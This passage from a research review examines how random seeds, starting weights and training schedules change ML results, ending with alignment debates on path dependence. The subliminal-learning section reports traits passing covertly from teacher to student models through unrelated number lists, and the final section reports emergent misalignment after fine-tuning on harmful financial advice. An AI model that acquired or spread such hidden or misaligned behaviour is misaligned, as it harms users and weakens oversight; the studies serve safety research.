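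The first of ten pretraining runs of one model, LXMERT, was the worst. It scored about 10 points below LXMERT's average at finding the right caption for a photograph, so a comparison based on that run would have badly underrated the model. These runs were half as long as those of LXMERT's developers, so its unusually large spread may partly reflect unfinished training. But the scores of all five models could vary by more than a point on several tasks. Scores also varied when the researchers fine-tuned one pretrained copy of each model ten times. The standard deviation averaged 0.3 points, and the best and worst runs were often a point or more apart.

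Some differences between individual models remained significant on every task. UNITER, for instance, was better than the others at locating an object from a description. The researchers found a significant difference between the two designs on only one of five measures and conclude that the designs perform equally well, which is a stronger claim than the evidence allows. On three of the other four measures, the p-values were between 0.001 and 0.007, and the differences failed to count as significant only because the threshold was very strict. The researchers also left LXMERT out of this test, so a single model represented the dual-stream design.

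### Retraining an image generator

Developers of image generators often draw several sets of images from one trained network and report how much the score varies between sets. This error bar also omits the variation from retraining the network. For the 25 generators that Dufour and colleagues trained, retraining changed the FID score 3.2 times as much as drawing new images did, with standard deviations of 0.44 and 0.14. Averaging over ten times as many sets of images would reduce the standard deviation from sampling to about 0.04 but would not change the one from retraining.

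The standard deviation was 0.34 when only the random noise added to the images during training varied, 0.29 when only the starting weights varied, and 0.22 when only the data order varied. GPU rounding alone gave 0.05, less than the variation from sampling.

With the largest generator, the luckiest of about 20 runs needed 1 million updates to reach the score that the unluckiest reached after 2 million. Someone who compared only those two runs could report that a method doubles training speed when only the seed differed. This is an extreme case, since the average gap between two randomly chosen runs is less than a third of the gap between the best and worst of twenty.

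Dufour and colleagues advise treating differences in FID below about 2 per cent as inconclusive. This threshold is too low for comparing single runs. The standard deviation between seeds was about 1.3 per cent of the score, so two runs of the same generator would differ by more than 2 per cent about 28 per cent of the time. The rule of 2.77 standard deviations gives a threshold of 3.6 per cent, which agrees with the stricter figure of 3 to 4 per cent elsewhere in their paper.

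### Sampling seeds in tests of mathematical reasoning

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) measured how much random word choice changes a finished model's scores. They tested nine models 20 times each, changing only the seed that controls this choice. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, a single model's scores varied by up to 15 points. Each problem is worth 3.3 points, so a few lucky answers can change a ranking.

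They then retested published reasoning models under the same conditions. The table gives each starting model's average accuracy over ten attempts at AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, before and after further training.

| Trained model | Type of training | AIME 2024, before (%) | AIME 2024, after (%) | AIME 2025, before (%) | AIME 2025, after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS2 | Reinforcement learning on a distilled model | 28.7 | 31.3 | 22.3 | 22.7 |
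| DeepScaleR | Reinforcement learning on a distilled model | 28.7 | 37.0 | 22.3 | 30.3 |
| Oat-Zero 7B | Reinforcement learning on a base model | 20.7 | 28.0 | 8.7 | 8.8 |
| Open Reasoner Zero | Reinforcement learning on a base model | 3.3 | 19.7 | 0.0 | 15.7 |
| OpenThinker | Supervised fine-tuning on written reasoning | 12.3 | 30.5 | 7.3 | 26.0 |

The claimed gains held up worst for reinforcement learning on a distilled model, which had already learned from a stronger model's reasoning. The developers of the Open-RS models had reported improvements of 10 to 15 per cent, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement. DeepScaleR was the only model in this group with clear gains on several tests. Reinforcement learning did improve base models, which have only been pretrained, although some of the gains on AIME 2024 did not extend to AIME 2025. Open Reasoner Zero beat the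 instruction-tuned version released by its base model's developer on five of six tests. Supervised fine-tuning on written reasoning produced the most consistent gains.

Hochlehnert and colleagues did not retrain any of these models. Their results show that DeepScaleR is better than the model it started from, but another run of the same recipe might have gained more or less. The evidence for supervised fine-tuning as a general approach is stronger, because several teams had used it and most of their models improved.

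### When a few runs are enough

Repeating a long pretraining run many times is too expensive for most teams. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026) and *The Surprising Effectiveness of Shared Memory in Looped Transformers* (2026), which both propose new language-model designs, call it prohibitive to repeat every run at every size and report repeated runs only for small models.

This was enough to confirm their results at that size. In the study of looped transformers, four seeds per design gave a standard deviation of at most 0.08 in perplexity, a measure based on the loss, while the main gaps between designs were 0.40 to 1.05. By the formula above, one run of each design would have been enough to detect these gaps. In the other study, three seeds were enough to find significant differences in loss of 0.015 and 0.050. The checks do not show whether seed variance is equally small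 in larger models.

A few runs can also be enough to detect a large effect on other measures. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) compared two training methods with three seeds each, and the worst run of the new method beat the best run of the old one on all four measures. That alone is weak evidence, because if the methods were equally good, one method's runs would all beat the other's on any one measure one time in ten. The size of the gap is more convincing. The methods differed by 4 to 5 points in the share of problems solved at the first attempt, while the published run of each method was within 0.15 points of the average of its two repeats.

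Repeating only the older method takes less compute than repeating every method, and researchers can judge each variant against the spread of the older method's results. This works if the variants have similar seed variance, but they don't always. In the comparison of vision-and-language models, for example, LXMERT varied far more than the others.

Some measures vary little across seeds. All three Greek runs reasoned in Greek almost every time, whereas the original model never did so on 1,000 questions. Their reasoning was typically 132, 148 and 152 words long, compared with about 1,000 words for the original. Seed variance could not plausibly explain changes this large. The steady length is better evidence of stability than the language measure, which was near its maximum and so had little room to vary. But the share of answers without the requested final line ranged from 3 to 41 per cent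 across the same three models, so a measure of behaviour is not necessarily more stable than accuracy.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos later used reinforcement learning to reduce those missing lines. Three runs with different rewards for correct and well-formed answers cut the share from 24 per cent to between 2.5 and 5.6 per cent, while a run with random rewards ended at 22 per cent. Although they used only one seed per reward, the three similar results make luck an unlikely explanation.

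### Paired seeds and equal tuning

Researchers can sometimes save runs by training both methods with the same set of seeds and comparing the results in pairs. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the two methods' scores across seeds, the average difference over $n$ pairs has a variance of

$$\frac{2\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{n}$$

If the correlation between paired runs is 0.5, pairing halves the number of runs needed, so the smaller Greek effect would take 20 runs of each recipe instead of 40. If there is no correlation, pairing doesn't reduce the number of runs and can make a difference harder to detect. With three runs of each recipe, for example, the average difference must exceed 4.30 standard errors to be significant if the runs are paired, compared with 2.78 if they are not.

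Sharing a seed is most likely to produce a useful correlation when the methods are nearly the same, because both can start from the same weights and use the same data order. Even then, a small change can send training in a different direction, as GPU rounding did in the Countdown experiments. A single shared seed may also favour one of the methods. Comparing the models question by question reduces test-set noise, because both answer the same easy and hard questions, but it does not reduce seed variance.

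Unequal tuning also creates a best-of-$n$ effect. If a team tries 20 settings for its own method and only one for the older method, its best score will be about 1.9 standard deviations above average even if the settings make no difference. Giving both methods the same number of trials removes this advantage if their scores vary equally, but if they don't, the method with more variable scores benefits. If two methods have the same average but standard deviations of 1 and 2 points, the second method's best score from ten runs will be about 1.5 points higher than the first's.

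Equal tuning does not prevent false winners either, since both sides in the best-of-50 experiment had the same number of runs. Tuning on single runs can also select a setting that often fails. In Dufour and colleagues' tests without guidance, a sampling adjustment, the image generators scored best on average at the highest learning rate tried, but 3 of 10 runs of the smallest model broke down at that rate. Adjusting guidance separately for each network roughly halved the relative spread between seeds but changed which seeds ranked highest. It is safer to choose the settings first, then train both methods again with new seeds and report all of those runs.

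*We need to talk about random seeds* (2022) argues that the right procedure depends on what is being compared. It recommends tuning the seed like any other setting to compare the best models that two methods can produce. It recommends varying the other settings as well to compare the methods in general, because runs that differ only in their seed are a small and biased sample of what a method can produce. Tuning the seed makes sense if someone plans to use the chosen model itself, but a lucky seed is unlikely to help anyone who uses the method to train a model on new data.

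The most thorough comparison would repeat the whole tuning process for every run, but this takes a great deal of computation. Bouthillier and colleagues found that researchers can come close to it with 51 times less computation by tuning once and then varying as many sources of randomness as possible, including which examples go into the training and test sets. If only the seed varies, a method may score higher in every run just because it suits one particular split of the data.

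## How much depends on the initial parameters

A new seed usually changes both the starting weights and the data order, so variation across seeds can't be attributed to either one alone. Dodge and colleagues paired each set of starting weights with each data order for BERT, as did Yang and Park in a ten-by-ten grid, and neither factor explained much of the variation on its own. The starting weights could still matter in one of three ways. They may determine the outcome, so that runs from the same weights end up alike even if the data comes in a different order. They may be detectable in the finished model but make little difference to what it does. Or training may be so sensitive that any small disturbance, including a change in starting weights, changes the outcome.

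### One weight changed by one bit

Summers and Dinneen trained a 14-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10 twice, changing only the starting value of one weight in the first layer. They moved it to the nearest number the computer can store, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. The two networks' accuracy differed by 0.18 percentage points after one pass through the training data, 2.3 after two and 10.4 after three. Both networks finished at about 90 per cent accuracy.

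They then made 100 such runs, changing a different randomly chosen weight each time, and compared them with 100 runs for each of the usual sources of randomness.

| What varied between runs | Standard deviation of accuracy (points) | Test images on which two runs disagree (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All starting weights | 0.23 | 10.7 |
| Data order | 0.25 | 10.6 |
| Data augmentation | 0.23 | 10.7 |
| GPU rounding | 0.22 | 10.5 |
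| All of these together | 0.26 | 10.7 |
| One starting weight, by one bit | 0.21 | 10.6 |

The middle column adds little to the last. If two runs disagree on 10.7 per cent of 10,000 images and their answers vary independently, accuracy should have a standard deviation of about 0.23 points. Runs that shared every starting weight but one disagreed about as often as runs that shared none, which is strong evidence against the idea that starting weights decide which images a network gets wrong.

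The result held for larger classifiers and for a small language model, but not in every case. On MNIST, an easy task where the classifier was over 99 per cent accurate, keeping the starting weights did make the networks more alike. Runs disagreed on 0.30 per cent of images after a one-bit change, compared with 0.54 per cent with new starting weights. In linear models, which have no hidden layer, a one-bit change did not alter any answers. Their loss surface has only one minimum, so every run moves towards the same solution. Adding one hidden layer was enough to make the models sensitive to the change.

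All these tests used familiar images, so starting weights could still have more influence on unfamiliar inputs, where runs with equal scores can differ much more.

### When runs stop diverging

Sensitivity at the start of training need not last. To find out when it ends, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, trained image classifiers for some number of steps, made two copies, and finished training the copies with different data orders and augmentation. They measured the error along the straight line between the weights of the two finished networks. If it stayed less than 2 percentage points above the two networks' average error, they called the network stable from the step at which they copied it. They averaged each result over nine combinations of starting weights and later randomness.

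| Network | Images | Share of training before runs become stable |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | 0% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 20% |

Only the smallest network was stable from the start. When the researchers copied any of the others before training, networks with weights partway between those of the two trained copies did no better than guessing. In these larger networks, the weights a little way into training determined which low-loss region a run would reach, but the starting weights did not.

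Copies made later also have less time left to separate, which could make them look more stable than they are. Frankle and colleagues checked this with ResNet-20 and VGG-16 by training every pair of copies for a full-length run, with the learning-rate schedule restarted, and the results did not change.

A run may settle into a low-loss region early in training while much of its behaviour is still undetermined. In another experiment, Summers and Dinneen trained networks identically for the first 50 of 500 passes through CIFAR-10 and then let them differ. Final accuracy varied nearly as much as if the runs had differed from the start, although ResNet-20 in the study by Frankle and colleagues would have been stable long before that point. The two studies measured different things, so their results need not conflict. Two networks can lie in the same low-loss region and still answer individual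 questions differently, as BERT models in the larger of Juneja and colleagues' two groups did. Ten Countdown runs restarted from one saved state, halfway through training, also ended with very different rates of admitting failure.

Changing the data order disturbs a run at every remaining step. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, wanted to know what a single disturbance does. They removed all other randomness, trained a network to step $t$, copied it, and changed the copy's weights once:

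$$\theta_t' = \theta_t + \sigma\,\varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is random noise on the scale of the network's starting weights, and $\sigma$ sets its size. Both copies then trained on the same batches in the same order, with the same augmentation. The researchers measured the loss barrier between the two networks after training.

In a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, adding noise with a $\sigma$ of 0.0001 or changing a single weight at the start of training led to large barriers. The same disturbances had much less effect when applied after 0.5 per cent of training. Halfway through training, even noise with a $\sigma$ of 0.1 produced only a small barrier.

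Reordering a network's units changes its weights but not its output, so the networks might have learned the same function with their units in a different order. Kwok and colleagues tried to undo any reordering, but this did not lower the barriers. That result is not conclusive, because their method does not always find the best match, but the networks' internal representations also differed. Using a wider, shallower network and raising the learning rate more slowly each made training more stable, but even together they did not remove the sensitivity at the start.

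Pretrained networks can withstand much larger disturbances than randomly initialised ones. Longer pretraining made fine-tuning more stable in image classifiers, but less consistently in language models. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned copies of one MultiBERT model saved after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million pretraining updates. On two of five tasks, the copy with the most pretraining gave the largest barriers. Longer pretraining also reduced stability in OLMo, a model that predicts the next word, when they fine-tuned it on mathematics problems.

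### A fingerprint from before training

Starting weights can remain detectable in a trained model even if they do not decide what it does. *SeedPrints* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for telling which starting weights a trained language model came from. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (Li, Tong and colleagues, 2026), by an overlapping team, explains why the method works.

An untrained language model can predict some tokens far more often than others, and which ones can depend on the random seed. Li, Tong and their co-authors fed random tokens to an untrained GPT-2-style model with 1.2 billion parameters. With one seed, its most common prediction was token 23062 at every input length they tried, and with another it was token 20694. On inputs of 1,024 tokens, token 20694 made up 10.2 per cent of predictions with the second seed, whereas an even spread over the vocabulary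 of about 50,000 would give each token 0.002 per cent. The bias was much weaker in a small LLaMA-style model, where the most common token never exceeded 0.09 per cent of predictions.

The bias comes from how the network processes numbers. Many networks use a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose two unrelated inputs produce two long lists of random numbers centred on zero. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists pointing in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones, is about 0. After ReLU neither list contains a negative number, so the lists partly overlap and their expected similarity rises to $1/\pi$, or about 0.32. The attention layers of an untrained model then roughly average the lists from all earlier positions. Averaging $T$ of them keeps what they have in common and cancels much of the rest, which raises the similarity between two different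 inputs to

$$\frac{T}{T + \pi - 1}$$

or 0.98 for 128 tokens. The network's internal state therefore points in nearly the same direction whatever the input, and the random starting weights determine that direction. Tokens whose output weights happen to point the same way become the favourites. Real models use somewhat different functions and other components that weaken the effect, but the principle is the same.

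The researchers compare two models by feeding both the same random inputs and finding the parts of the final internal layer that tend to be most active in both. They then test whether the activity of these parts rises and falls together in the two models more than chance would produce. They trained four small models on about 10 billion tokens, using the same text in the same order and changing only the starting weights. The p-values ranged from about $4 \times 10^{-10}$ to 0.0006 when they compared each trained model with its own starting weights, and from 0.035 to 0.43 when they compared it with another model's. With a threshold of 0.01, the test identified the right starting weights in every comparison.

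The trace is nevertheless weak. The correlations were small, and their distribution overlapped with that for unrelated models, so detecting the trace required combining evidence from thousands of inputs. Because those inputs were random tokens, the experiment does not show that the trace affects answers to ordinary questions.

The method also matched Llama-2-7B with CodeLlama-7B (p = 0.002), which Meta had trained on another 500 billion tokens. This is impressive for tracing where a model came from, but the two models share all of Llama 2's pretraining as well as its random starting weights.

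Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, found that it is possible to tell which of several models wrote a text from the text alone, even if the models had the same training data and differed only in their seed. However, these recognisable differences result from the whole training run and need not come from the starting weights.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

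Subliminal learning is another sign that the initial parameters have a lasting influence. It is the effect behind the Pythia experiments in which a student model picked up a teacher's favourite animal from lists of numbers. Cloud and co-authors, who discovered the effect, found it when the teacher and student started as the same model, but not when their starting weights were independent.

Their explanation relies on shared weights, and a simplified version is short. Let $\theta_0$ be the weights that teacher and student have in common, and let $\Delta$ be the small change that gave the teacher its preference. That change alters the teacher's outputs on any input by about $J\Delta$, where the matrix $J$ contains the slope of each output with respect to each weight. If the student takes one step towards the teacher's outputs under a squared-error loss, its weights change by $\eta J^\top J\Delta$.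 The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is

$$\Delta^\top\left(\eta\, J^\top J\,\Delta\right) = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

This can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, even if the input has nothing to do with animals. A student with different weights has a different $J$, so the argument no longer applies.

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by treating the teacher as a random network that turns a preference into a slight shift in its numbers. Only a student containing the same random network can recover the preference from that shift. *Beyond Owls* (2026) extends the effect from preferences to skills. A model got better at counting letters after training on a letter-counting expert model's answers to unrelated instructions, but again the effect did not transfer between different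 base models.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* argues that shared weights are not necessary. Its Pythia students sometimes learned a preference for an animal from an unrelated teacher, though weakly. A test with fewer runs could easily have missed such a small effect, but this study trained thousands of students with many settings and counted how many favoured the animal more than every control student did. For Pythia students with unrelated teachers, the count was 5,010, while chance would rarely have produced more than 586.

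The same study provides some evidence that random starting weights still matter after full pretraining. Pythia students that shared only their starting weights with the teacher beat every control more than twice as often as students unrelated to it. The median rise in the animal's probability was 6.0 points in the first group and 0.8 in the second. But the pattern did not recur in a second family of models, OLMo. There, 37 per cent of students beat every control when they shared only the teacher's starting weights, the same as when they shared neither its starting weights nor its training text. The figure was 48 per cent when they shared only the text. In both families, transfer was by far the strongest between copies of the same pretrained model.

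Part of the signal does not seem to depend on a hidden code in the sequences. When the researchers replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that matched only their frequencies, students of the same Pythia model still showed 40 to 92 per cent of the original effect. In OLMo, the share was only 5 to 36 per cent.

Subliminal learning is also fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it weakened when LoRA added too few or too many weights, and disappeared when they trained all the model's weights. It also depended on the standing instruction at the top of the conversation. In one setting, a student mentioned wolves in 50 per cent of its answers about its preferences when the instruction was the same as in training, but in only 13 per cent when there was no instruction, compared with 9 per cent before training. *Tracing Subliminal Learning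 Through Pretraining* did find transfer in Pythia-160M when all the weights were trainable, so LoRA is not necessary. Nief and colleagues also report that the random seed used to generate the teacher's numbers affected the result much more than the student's training seed.

### Starting weights chosen on purpose

Random starting weights may make little difference compared with other random ones, but that does not mean that starting weights in general are unimportant. An experiment from 2025 searched for good ones. The researchers used meta-learning, in which an outer training process adjusts the starting weights so that ordinary training from them goes well on many related problems:

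$$\min_{\theta_0}\; \sum_{k} L_k\big(\mathrm{Train}(\theta_0, k)\big)$$

Here $\mathrm{Train}(\theta_0, k)$ is the network produced by training on problem $k$ from the starting weights $\theta_0$, and $L_k$ is its loss on new examples of that problem.

The researchers meta-trained 430 models of four common architectures on three tasks that call for different kinds of generalisation. Architectures that normally perform differently performed much more alike after meta-training, and in some cases the differences vanished. Well-chosen starting weights can thus produce some of the effects that people usually credit to a network's design. However, every architecture still generalised poorly to problems far from those in its meta-training.

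This does not conflict with the one-bit experiment. Random starting weights all come from the same bell curve, which contains no information about the task, so swapping one draw for another gives the network nothing useful. Meta-learned weights carry information from many earlier problems, and random sampling would practically never produce them. Pretrained weights are the most familiar example of starting weights that carry information. Pretraining greatly improves how BERT handles language, although replacing one random set of starting weights with another usually changes its average score very little.

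### The path-dependence debate

AI alignment researchers have debated these questions under the name of path dependence. Hebbar and Hubinger (2022), in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, define it as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of the training process. If path dependence is high, small changes in training can alter how the model treats unfamiliar inputs, and what a network learns early shapes what it can learn later. If it is low, training reaches much the same solution regardless of the order in which the network learns things. They do not take a side, but they call for experiments.

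Path dependence matters partly for a practical reason. Developers may be able to work out what goals a model has while it is still fairly simple, but not once it has become more capable. What they find halfway through training is likely to remain true at the end if path dependence is high. If it is low, late training may replace the mechanisms they examined, and the early check is then weak evidence about the finished model.

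Consistency between laboratories, by contrast, is easier to achieve if small details matter little, because a rough copy of a recipe should then be good enough. If small details do matter, two laboratories that follow roughly the same recipe could get models that behave differently, and one could not rely on the other's safe result without copying its procedure very closely.

Hebbar and Hubinger leave open whether consistency over time and consistency between runs trade off. Later experiments suggest they need not. In Yang and Park's study, the runs differed a great deal and the differences appeared early, so a check partway through would have been informative. The Countdown runs also differed a great deal, but a run's halfway rank for admitting failure barely predicted its final rank. A developer could therefore face both large differences between runs and early checks that do not predict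 the final results.

In the comments on the post, one sceptic expected "basically no path dependence" in most current architectures, because results in the field replicate well, and proposed a bet on it. Another commenter pointed to Dodge and colleagues' BERT runs and to the large differences between seeds in reinforcement learning, and argued that path dependence varies between training processes. The commenter added that low path dependence is hard to prove, because it requires showing that two models are equivalent on nearly all inputs.

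The sceptic's argument holds for average scores but not for behaviour those scores don't measure, as the hundred BERT models showed. The evidence better fits a third commenter's view that path dependence is low for the loss but moderate to high for particular behaviours and internal representations.

One person who replied to the sceptic gave a small demonstration with a two-layer network. The network learned one decision boundary when it trained normally. It learned a different one when it trained for about 100 steps with a penalty on the size of its weights and then continued without the penalty, and this second boundary lasted for at least 5,000 further steps. The person added that even if almost every random start led to the same result, a simple intervention could lead to a different one, including one that random starts would reach once in $10^{15}$ runs. The response was that this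 is probably true but should not count as path dependence, because the path hardly matters among the runs that the procedure normally produces.

Much of this disagreement is about terminology, but it is useful to distinguish chance variation from deliberate intervention. Comparing seeds measures only how much results vary by chance. It cannot show how much someone could change a model by intervening early in training, just as comparing random starting weights could not have shown what meta-learning can do.

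Another commenter predicted that the path dependence most relevant to safety would arise when a model's behaviour affects the data it is later trained on. The Countdown experiments, where rounding alone changed how often a model reported that it had failed, are a good example.

*Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning*, a 2023 post, argues that fine-tuning is path-dependent when pretraining stops long before the model has learned all it can from its data. Its main evidence is that fine-tuned BERT models often have loss barriers between them, whereas the weights of models with longer pretraining, such as RoBERTa, can often be averaged without harming performance. The largest language models of the time saw their training data only once, so the post predicts that their fine-tuning will vary between runs.

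Kwok and colleagues later found that more pretraining sometimes made fine-tuning less stable, which does not fit this prediction well. The amount of pretraining alone does not seem to predict how much fine-tuned models will differ.

### Different schedules, similar misalignment

A more direct test of low path dependence is to deliberately change the course of training and see whether the result changes. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) ran this test on emergent misalignment, the spread of bad behaviour to unrelated subjects, in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice, using learning rates that fell smoothly, fell and restarted, or rose and fell in cycles. They hoped that one of these schedules would produce a model that learned the financial advice but stayed well behaved on other subjects.

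To test whether any training schedule improved behaviour without raising the loss, the researchers looked for the largest gap in alignment score between two runs where the better-scoring run also had the lower training loss. Another language model gave the scores, from 0 to 100. With only 24 test questions, the largest gap was between 10 and 19 points, depending on the questions and the type of score. With 200 or more questions, it shrank to between 1.5 and 4 points. The apparent successes had mostly come from using too few questions, and the researchers report no schedule that gave meaningfully better behaviour at a similar loss. In general, the better a run had learned the financial advice, the worse it behaved elsewhere.

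This is evidence for low path dependence in one setting. Changing the learning rate throughout training disturbs a run much more than changing one weight, and average behaviour still followed the training loss. But the schedule experiment used one model and one dataset, trained only LoRA's added weights, and started every run from the same instruction-tuned model. It also compared averages over many questions, which can stay the same while individual answers change.

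The researchers varied schedules rather than seeds, so they did not measure ordinary seed variance either. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments with insecure code, a second seed roughly doubled the measured effect in one large model. The training data may explain part of the contrast with Countdown. Every financial example showed the model giving harmful advice, so each run was pushed strongly in the same direction, whereas the reward in Countdown did not specify whether a model should admit failure.
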